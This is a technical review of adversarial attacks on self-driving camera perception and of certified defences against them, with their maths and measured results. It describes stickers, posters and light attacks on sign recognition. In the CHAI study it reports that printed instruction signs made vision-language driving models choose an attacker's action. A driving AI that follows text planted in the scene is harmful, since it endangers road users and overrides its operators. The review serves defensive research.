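# Certified defences for camera perception in autonomous driving

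## Camera perception, attacks and certificates

A self-driving car relies on cameras to find the road, read signs and notice other road users. Neural networks do most of this work, and small deliberate changes to an image can make them give wrong answers. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, and have evaluated most of them by attacking their own systems and reporting how often the attacks failed. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output. Researchers first developed certified defences for image classification, where a system gives one label to one picture, and have since extended them to the harder tasks that driving needs.

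### From camera to driving decision

A camera delivers each frame as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network, which is a function with millions of parameters fitted to labelled examples, turns this grid into a description of the scene, including the locations of stop signs, pedestrians and drivable road. Other software tracks these objects from frame to frame, predicts where they will move, and plans a path and a speed. Controllers convert the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Many vehicles also carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The stages are not always this separate, because some newer designs train a single network to go from images to a planned path.

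An error in camera perception can affect how the car brakes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the example of a maliciously modified traffic sign that misleads the vehicle's decision-making system. The survey also lists attacks on vehicle detection, lane segmentation, trajectory prediction and lidar. But other parts of the system may compensate for a perception error. A tracker that has followed a stop sign for the last twenty frames may keep it through one frame in which the network misses it, and a stored map may also contain the sign. A certificate for the network addresses whether the perception error can occur, but not how the car would respond to it.

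Research on certificates for driving concentrates on three image tasks. One is sign classification, in which the network takes a cropped picture of one sign, scores every label in a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score.

An object detector takes the whole frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Some detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, while others first propose regions and then classify each one (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*). A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it can miss an object, mislabel it, put its box in the wrong place or report one that isn't there.

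Semantic segmentation labels every pixel with a class, such as road surface, vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or vegetation. *AD-SAM* (2025), which adapts a general segmentation model to driving, treats the resulting dense map as a fundamental part of driving perception.

### One stop sign, three threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states the definition in its broadest form, using an oracle, which is a source of true labels such as a panel of people. An input is adversarial if the model's label differs from the oracle's. Nobody can compute such an oracle, so researchers work with a threat model, a stated set of changes that the attacker may make. An input might be a 32 by 32 pixel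 crop containing a stop sign, with every colour value scaled to between 0 and 1.

An ℓp perturbation may change every pixel of an image x, but the altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, a common setting, each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, and a person would still see the same sign. The ℓ2 norm limits the total Euclidean length of the change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8. This threat model suits an attacker who can edit the digital image. It fits attacks on the street less well, because an attacker using paint or light can't control each pixel separately.

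In an adversarial patch attack, by contrast, the attacker can change the pixels in a limited region to any values but cannot alter the rest of the image. A sticker of 8 by 8 pixels covers about 6% of the crop. The threat model has to specify the size, shape, number and allowed locations of the patches. Zheng and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a detector miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report one that is not. A patch on the stop sign could hide the sign, and a patch on a nearby wall could make the detector report a nonexistent object.

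A semantic transformation changes the whole image through a few physical parameters, for example by making the sign 10% brighter or tilting the camera by five degrees. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) mentions colour shifts, rotation and translation as known attacks of this kind, and notes that they can look natural while being very large in ℓp terms. A driver would barely notice if 0.1 were added to each of the stop sign's 3,072 colour values, but that change has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5 and an ℓ∞ norm more than three times the 8/255 limit.

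A proof for one of these sets therefore transfers poorly to the others. For example, a certificate for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 does not cover the sticker or the brighter sign.

### The "for all" claim

A certificate of correctness is the claim that the network's answer F(x′) is correct for every x′ in A(x), the set of altered images that the threat model allows around x. For a classifier, *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), restates this as a minimisation. The quantity minimised over A(x) is the score of the true class minus the score of another class. If the minimum is above zero for every other class, no attack within A(x) can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

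Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for large networks, so most methods compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. These methods are conservative, so when one fails to certify an image, either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose to rule one out. Some methods are also probabilistic, meaning the proof holds with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%, over the method's own random sampling.

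Empirical robustness is accuracy under the attacks that have been tried. An attack is a search through A(x), and it may find nothing only because the search was poor. According to Li and colleagues, attacks give an overestimate of the true robustness and proofs give an underestimate.

The overestimates have often been large. The test that matters is the adaptive attack, which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) as one built after the defence is fully specified, using all knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They found that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and built attacks to circumvent them. Most attacks compute the gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises the model's error fastest, and step along it. A defence that scrambles the gradient,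 say with rounding or random noise, stops those attacks, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows this can find them by replacing the scrambling operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Later designers learned to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked against all of them, so the attack had to be tuned to each one.

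A case from 2026 shows how the error arises. The defence doubles the number of classes, so that every real class has a "dummy" twin. Training steers altered images of a class into its twin, and a final step converts the twin back into the real label. AutoAttack, the standard test suite, is designed only to knock the true class off the top score. The easiest way to do so is to push the image into the twin, which the final step then converts back into the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this defence scored 58.61% under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote an attack that pushes down the true class and its twin together, and the score fell to 29.52% under the same threat model. They write that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, although an attack cannot certify robustness.

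Zheng and colleagues tested eleven patch defences and report that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing ones, though a few, including PAD, resisted them. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to a complex segmentation model that makes its gradients hard to optimise, which is not reassuring given the history above. The evidence is stronger for adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defences that withstand adaptive evaluation, though with lower accuracy on clean images and poor transfer to other threat models.

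Making models larger has not removed the problem either. Zhang and colleagues altered images with a roughly decade-old gradient method, using only public models to compute the changes. The images misled commercial systems of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 22% to 100% across six models in the measured attacks. Tailored attacks may also be getting easier to write. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as teaching exercises but only 9 of 51 from real research code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

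### Unchanged and correct

Many certificates prove less than the formula above. They prove only that the output stays constant, meaning F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in A(x). The output is also correct for every x′ in A(x) only if F(x) is correct and the true answer is the same throughout A(x).

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines certified pixel accuracy, which requires the true label map, and certified stability, which compares the output only with the network's own prediction. A researcher can compute both on a labelled test set, but a moving car has no true labels and can compute only stability. Stability is still useful when someone may have altered the camera image by up to ε. The unaltered image is then within ε of the one the car received. If the certificate shows that the label is constant across that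 whole region, the car gets the same label it would have got from the unaltered image, whether or not that label is correct.

The argument fails if the attacker changes the image by more than ε. Ghiasi and colleagues built an attack that deliberately exceeds ε by adding large, smooth, nearly colourless shading that people hardly notice. This moves the image deep into the region of a wrong class, where all the neighbouring images get the same wrong label, so the defence issues a valid certificate for that label. In one example the altered photograph received a certified radius of 0.24, against 0.13 for the original, so a large radius is no evidence that an image is genuine. On CIFAR-10 the altered images had larger radii on average than the natural ones at every noise level tested. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in a thousand categories, this held only at the lowest noise level.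 *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the general point that certificates cannot intrinsically distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because both can have them.

A threat model can also be too broad, allowing changes that alter the correct label. In their work on invariance, Tramèr and colleagues took a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit so that people read a different number, while the model kept its original answer, as certified. It matched the human label on 60% of the images from an automated attack and 12% of those made by hand. Handwritten digits are unusual in allowing such large radii, so this is unlikely to be a problem for stop signs under today's ℓp certificates. Patches pose a greater risk, because a sticker over the "3" of a 30 km/h sign may make the limit impossible for anyone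 to read. If the model's output is certified to stay the same, it would then be only a guess.

### Counting with ten images

Suppose a researcher tests a defended sign classifier on ten photographs, tries to certify each prediction at radius ε, and runs one attack with perturbations limited to ε.

| Photographs | Answer on the unaltered image | Certified at ε | Answer under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
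| 1–4 | correct | yes | correct |
| 5–6 | correct | no | correct |
| 7 | correct | no | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | yes | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | no | wrong |
| 10 | abstains | no | abstains |

Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, is 70%, and empirical robustness is 60%. Certified accuracy is 40% because it counts only images that are both correct and certified. Counting every certified image would give 50%, because photograph 8 is certified but incorrect. The true accuracy under the worst attack is at least 40% and at most 60%. The uncertainty comes entirely from photographs 5 and 6, on which one attack failed but another might succeed.

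Real results show the same ordering. On ImageNet, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5.

The defence abstains on photograph 10 because it cannot certify any output. How to score an abstention depends on the use. Massena and colleagues count abstentions as errors because abstentions impede any system that depends on the output. That seems right for a car, which has to do something at the junction whether or not the classifier produces an output. Cohen and colleagues classify many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. Their method abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000, but they acknowledge that an attacker could force it to abstain far more often.

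### Why traffic scenes are hard

Most of the theory assumes an attacker who edits an image file. On the road, anyone with a printer or a projector can attack without access to the vehicle. The defender also cannot choose the threat model, because the same sign may carry a sticker, stand in unusual light and appear at an angle all at once.

The small size of distant signs in the image is a further difficulty. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a sign 75 centimetres across spans about 125 pixels at 10 metres, 25 at 50 metres and 12 at 100 metres. The sign's area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance, so the car has the least information when a warning would be most useful. Cohen and colleagues observe that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so noise-based certificates are poorly suited to small, distant signs.

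A segmentation model produces more than a million outputs for a single frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) identifies the need to verify them all at once as the particular difficulty of the task. If each pixel's certificate had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about a thousand would be wrong in every frame. On city street images, Massena and colleagues certified about 82% of pixels as correct for ℓ2 changes up to 0.1. That average can mislead, because the remaining 18% could include every pixel of a distant pedestrian.

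A certificate covers one image and its set A(x), so each new frame from a moving car needs a new certificate. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car's camera captures about 110 frames over the last 50 metres before a stop line. The car has about 33 milliseconds per frame for all processing, including planning. The fast method of Massena and colleagues takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, and the noise-based method they compared it with takes about 60 seconds.

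Weather changes every pixel at once, without an attacker. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole scene and low sun washes it out, and either can put an image far outside any small ℓp set around its clear-day version. Bad weather can also coincide with an attack. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test that combined an altered stop sign with severe sun glare. As the car approached, the perception system failed to give reliable or consistent input within the necessary safety margins. A certificate computed on such a frame covers only perturbations of the degraded image. If the network has already missed the sign in that image, the certificate can at most prove that the network also misses it under those perturbations.

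## Attacks tested on real signs, cameras and cars

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a neural network misread it. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), restricts the changes to the sign's surface and tunes them over many photographs, so that the same stickers keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. A version of RP2 aimed at the object detector YOLO v2 reportedly succeeded 63.5% of the time. The reported rate fell to 18.9% against a network it had not been tuned on. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives both figures and describes tests of such attacks on production cars.

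The lower figure matters more on the road, because carmakers keep their networks secret. An attacker has to tune the attack on a substitute network, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers to the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. The few later groups that tried their sign attacks on commercial vehicles tested one car model each, so their results are little evidence about other cars.

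### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, tuned each on two surrogate models, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car reads both kinds of sign and the other three read only one, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

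The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The published transfer rates predicted these results poorly. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, never worked, while RP2 was one of the two attacks that did. The team had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code, but on the original networks the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, or better.

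The average does not show how unevenly the risk was spread across the cars. The two working attacks succeeded in every run against the one vulnerable car, and the other three cars showed no weakness.

### Stored sign detections

The team found that most of the cars store signs by location. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the sign's original spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears from view.

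Storing detected signs makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m short intervals, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds independently in interval i with probability fᵢ. A hiding attack must succeed in every interval, so its chance of success is f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ). With five intervals and a 50% chance in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%.

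Success rates averaged over video frames can therefore greatly overstate an attack's success. On the network it was tuned for, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames over the last 30 metres. It worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car could see the sign and store it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the success rate falls to 6.6% when the car stores signs it has seen.

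Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on the four cars, though. The one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks worked did store them. Poor transfer between networks probably explains much of the result. The low test speed also made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so at normal speeds a hiding attack would have to last through far fewer intervals.

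Appearing attacks have since done much better on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) present DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertising but that sign-recognition networks classify as a particular sign. They printed the pictures as 60-centimetre posters and filmed them from 0 to 30 metres away at several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night. A research detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The rate was lowest for stop signs at night, at 47.8%, and stayed above 96% for the 5 km/h speed limit in all three kinds of light.

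The team then drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, and watched the dashboard. The false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, appeared in 97% of runs. After each run they moved the car away and cleared its stored signs so that no success counted twice. These are the strongest results so far on production vehicles, but they don't show that a car would brake for a false sign. The posters' disguise is also imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the image contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

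### Attacks with light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs and photographed the signs with types of camera common in driving research. They made ten patterns for each of five goals, which included making a speed limit read as a lower one, making a stop sign read as a speed limit, and hiding a sign altogether.

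With the camera 4 metres down the road from the sign, every pattern worked indoors. Outdoors, at the same light level, eight to ten of the ten patterns for each goal worked. The researchers also drove a camera towards the sign from 30 metres away, at 10 and 30 km/h, and the attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames. Ten patterns per goal is a small sample, and the networks were research models, not a carmaker's system.

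The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter, although Zimmer and colleagues argue that many carmakers leave the filter out because it is expensive and weakens night vision. The brightest conditions in the physical tests were about 1,100 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), whereas Ma and colleagues measured about 18,000 lux on a sunny day. The evidence therefore covers only shade, dusk and indoor car parks, and sunlight may well overpower a lamp of this strength.

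Another attack targets the way a camera builds its image. Many cameras take several exposures of a scene in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. The merging relies on the light staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at the camera, which brightens some exposures more than others. They call the attack FLASH and tested it on eight camera platforms.

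The results varied widely between cameras. With the light 2 metres away in a dim room, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a home security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places. One camera not using HDR also produced frames at least 50% darker in 27% of cases, so strong pulses can disturb a camera even when it isn't merging exposures.

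The parked car in this study ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. The pulsed light was 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian appeared brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen normally shows a green path when the road is clear, and it had shown a red path when an object blocked the way. Under the pulsed light, it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state, and they do not claim that detection or control failed.

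In simulations, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. In daylight, the effect was slight even at close range. A defence that discards an exposure before the merge if its brightness does not fit the others caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes, but only in a set-up where just the long exposure was corrupted.

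The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a network read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Another group used flickering LEDs to add stripes to the camera image, though people at the scene could not see them. The stripes appear because many sensors read the image row by row, so each row records a different moment of the flicker. Reflective patches that look harmless by day can also cause misreadings at night, when a car's headlights strike them.

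### Road surfaces and printed commands

Some cars build a map of the road as they drive, using a neural network that locates lane dividers, road edges and crossings in the camera images. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary-looking changes to a scene, such as shadows or a wet surface, that make the network fail. Their tool, MIRAGE, starts from a real driving image and uses an image generator to search for similar scenes that have the same road layout but lead the network to produce a worse map.

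On scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, MIRAGE's altered images suppressed 57.7% of the road boundaries that the network had detected. Adding pixel noise suppressed 72%, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, restored 81% of the boundaries lost to noise. The filter restored only 36% of those lost to MIRAGE, because it removes fine grain, which shadows don't have.

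Those figures are all for digital images, and the physical test was much smaller. Two team members chalked the rough outlines of two MIRAGE patterns onto a closed road and drove a camera car over them. In one case a lane divider vanished from the map, and in the other a nonexistent crossing appeared. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and gives no success rate. Even as a proof of concept, it is weak evidence. The same network missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of unaltered nuScenes samples, so a single drive before and after chalking cannot show that the chalk caused the change.

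Attackers can also put readable words in the scene. Some experimental driving systems pass camera images to a large vision-language model, which answers questions about the scene and then chooses an action. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs that carry instructions for the car. The researchers digitally added the signs to images given to DriveLM, a research system of this kind. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's action in 81.8% of cases. The rate was also 81.8% on images not used to design the signs, compared with 2.1% without a sign.

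InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action 51.3% of the time on the new images. It also chose that action 33.1% of the time with no sign present, so a good part of its apparent vulnerability is ordinary error.

For a physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and parked a second robot in the way of a small robot car, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the second robot, and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4% without a sign, and 54.3% and 42.1% with the sign in those two positions. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. Both models are now old, and these experiments do not show how current ones would respond.

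The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance in most of the team's comparisons. In a DriveLM test where the aim was to make the car proceed, suitable wording in plain colours succeeded 66.2% of the time with GPT-4o, and tuning the colours raised this to 84.2%. The model read the sign correctly but wrongly acted on it, whereas the stickers and posters work by making a network misread what is there.

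### Uncertified defences on OpenPilot and YOLO

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared several uncertified defences using recorded video and photographs rather than a moving car under attack. One task was OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. The attacks altered only the part of the image showing that vehicle. The strongest was Auto-PGD, a many-step gradient attack. For vehicles within 20 metres, it added an average of 34.45 metres to the estimated distance, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise.

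The table gives the average error under Auto-PGD. A positive error means the vehicle ahead seems farther away than it is, and a negative error means it seems closer.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | none |
| Reducing colour precision | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | about 20 ms |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | about 20 ms |
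| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | none |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

The three defences that helped most at close range all have drawbacks. Random resizing makes distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres closer than they are, which could cause needless braking. Adversarial training produced a model that placed vehicles at 60 to 80 metres about 43 metres too close on frames with nothing worse than random noise, although it has the best results in this table. Diffusion cleaning, in which an image generator redraws the picture without the perturbation, takes as long as the camera needs to capture 30 to 60 frames.

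An error of 5 metres at close range is still large for a car following another. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that, in simulation, OpenPilot had an accident in every run under perception attack when no separate safety mechanism was active.

The second task was stop-sign detection with YOLOv8, a widely used detector. Chen and colleagues scored it by mean average precision, which combines missed signs and false alarms into a figure from 0 to 100%. Diffusion cleaning again helped, raising the score under a simple one-step gradient attack from 72.7% to 97.8%. But training on RP2 stickers lowered the score under that same attack to 40.8%, so defending against one attack made the detector more vulnerable to another. Auto-PGD, normally a stronger attack, barely affected the undefended detector, which still scored 95.1%,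 while random noise lowered its score to 70.5%. This suggests that Auto-PGD was poorly suited to the task, and that a high score against it is weak evidence that a defence works.

All of these scores probably flatter the defences, because the researchers used fixed sets of attacked images and no adaptive attacks.

### Which threat models contain these attacks

Stickers fit the adversarial-patch model well. Posters also fit it if the certificate covers the whole camera frame and rules out false detections as well as missed ones.

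Existing certificates cover light attacks poorly. A near-infrared projection changes the colour of the entire sign face, so a patch large enough to contain it would leave no unaltered part of the sign for the classifier to use. A certificate for uniform brightness changes does not cover it either, because the pattern varies across the sign. Pulsed light is even harder to cover because it acts before the image is formed. A threat model would have to describe the pulses, the timing of the exposures and the software that merges them, which camera makers rarely disclose. An ℓp limit large enough to allow a frame to darken by 80% would also allow changes that erase the scene.

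A printed command occupies a limited region, so geometrically it is a patch. Current patch certificates cover outputs such as labels, boxes and pixel classes, but not the driving decisions of a vision-language model. If they were extended to guarantee that no text in a region of that size could change the car's action, the car could not obey a genuine temporary sign at roadworks. The defence would have to establish who has the authority to give an instruction, which a limit on pixel changes cannot express.

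| Attack | Threat model that would contain it | Current certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on signs (RP2) | Adversarial patch, with several patches allowed | Can cover it, within the certified size and number of patches |
| Posters read as signs (DiffSign) | Adversarial patch anywhere in the frame | Can cover it only if they rule out false detections |
| Altered pixels on the vehicle ahead (OpenPilot) | Patch or ℓp perturbation within that vehicle's outline | Can cover it only if they bound the distance estimate |
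| Altered road scenes (MIRAGE) | All scenes that a generator can produce with the same road layout | Certificates for single parameters such as brightness do not contain it; chalk marks alone would count as patches |
| Near-infrared projection | Any pattern of added light across the whole sign | **Not covered** |
| Pulsed light against HDR cameras (FLASH) | Light pulses combined with exposure timing and merging software | **Not covered** |
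| Stripes from flickering LEDs | Light flicker combined with row-by-row sensor readout | **Not covered** |
| Printed commands (CHAI) | Any readable instruction placed in the scene | **Not covered** |

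## Certificates from random noise for signs, objects and road pixels

Certificates for large vision networks usually cover perturbations within a small ℓ2 limit, although the physical attacks above were not designed to stay within one. This threat model is common because the certificates rely on randomized smoothing, which needs only a network's outputs on noisy images and no knowledge of its internal structure, so it works on networks far too large for exact proofs.

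### From votes to a radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier and x an image with colour values between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

With σ = 0.25, a typical colour value moves by about 64 of its 255 steps, and the picture looks heavily speckled. A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on such images, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy ones. The certificate applies to g, not f, so a car would have to run the whole vote to benefit from it.

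Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "stop sign". An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + δ. The proof has to show that f still classifies more than half of the noisy copies around x + δ as "stop sign", using no information about f except p.

Many classifiers would produce the same p, so the proof looks for the one that δ damages most. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every "stop sign" answer on the near side and every other answer on the far side. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The near side holds a share p of the original cloud, so the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂ reduces the "stop sign" share to

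Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

Earlier proofs for the same kind of noise gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius, R, cannot be increased without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same votes changes its answer. *Position* (2025) reviews several ways of deriving a radius from noisy votes and describes this type of worst-case analysis as the best performing.

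Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. It runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and picks the class predicted most often. It then counts how often the network predicts that class in a new, much larger batch. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound, a value that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p. Using this bound in place of p gives a radius that holds with 99.9% confidence.

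### A stop sign at σ = 0.25

The table applies these formulas to a 32 by 32 pixel crop of a stop sign, with invented vote counts.

| Noisy copies | Votes for "stop sign" | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.653 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.987 | 0.55 |

A unanimous vote of 100 copies gives a smaller radius than 990 votes out of 1,000, because 100 copies are too few to show that p is close to 1. The number of copies therefore limits the radius that can be certified. A radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, even if they all get the same answer.

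A radius of 0.49 is small for a sign. Spread evenly over the crop's 3,072 colour values, it allows each value to change by about 2.3 grey levels. If only an 8 by 8 pixel sticker changes, each value in it can change by about 9 levels. Brightening the whole crop by 0.1 is a change of ℓ2 size 5.5, about eleven times the radius.

More noise gives larger radii but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of test images as correct at radius 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Clean accuracy was 57% for the classifiers that did best at 1.0 and 2.0, and 44% for the one that did best at 3.0.

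The sampling is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, though a plain vote of 100 copies, with no radius, took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures takes over 1,500 hours of processor time. Its method instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, and calibrates the predictions once on held-out images. Such calibration normally guarantees that the radii are right for most images like those in the calibration set. An attacker can look for the exceptions, so the guarantee is probably weaker than one computed separately for each image.

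*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times faster. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with an ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) of up to 3.0, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The formula treats the network as approximately linear around each image, but real networks are not linear over the distances that the noise covers. The certificate is only as sound as the bound on the resulting error, so such a large gain calls for some caution.

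### Percentiles for box coordinates

Voting works for labels, but an object detector also outputs numbers, such as box coordinates. A defence can average a coordinate over the noisy copies, but the proof then has to allow for the most extreme values the coordinate could take. Suppose that in an image 1,024 pixels wide, the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at pixel 512 on average. With σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of up to 0.36, the proof guarantees only that this average stays between pixels 77 and 947.

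Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solved this by taking the median instead. Their result concerns any percentile: under a perturbation of ℓ2 size δ, the new q-th percentile is no higher than the old percentile at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + δ/σ),

and no lower than the old one at Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − δ/σ). For the median, q is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) is zero. With δ = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the new median must therefore lie between the old 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

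The proof turns the coordinate back into a vote on whether the edge lies at or below T, the old 92.5th percentile. Before the attack, 92.5% of the noisy copies vote yes. By the formula for classifiers, the perturbation can lower this share to 50% at worst. At least half of the copies still put the edge at or below T, so the new median cannot be above T. The same argument gives the lower limit.

The guarantee now depends on how much the detector's boxes move under noise, not on the width of the image. If the pedestrian's left edge has a standard deviation of 4 pixels across the copies, its certified range is about 506 to 518. Sampling widens the range slightly. With 2,000 copies and the 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues require for each coordinate, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th smallest value instead of the 1,850th.

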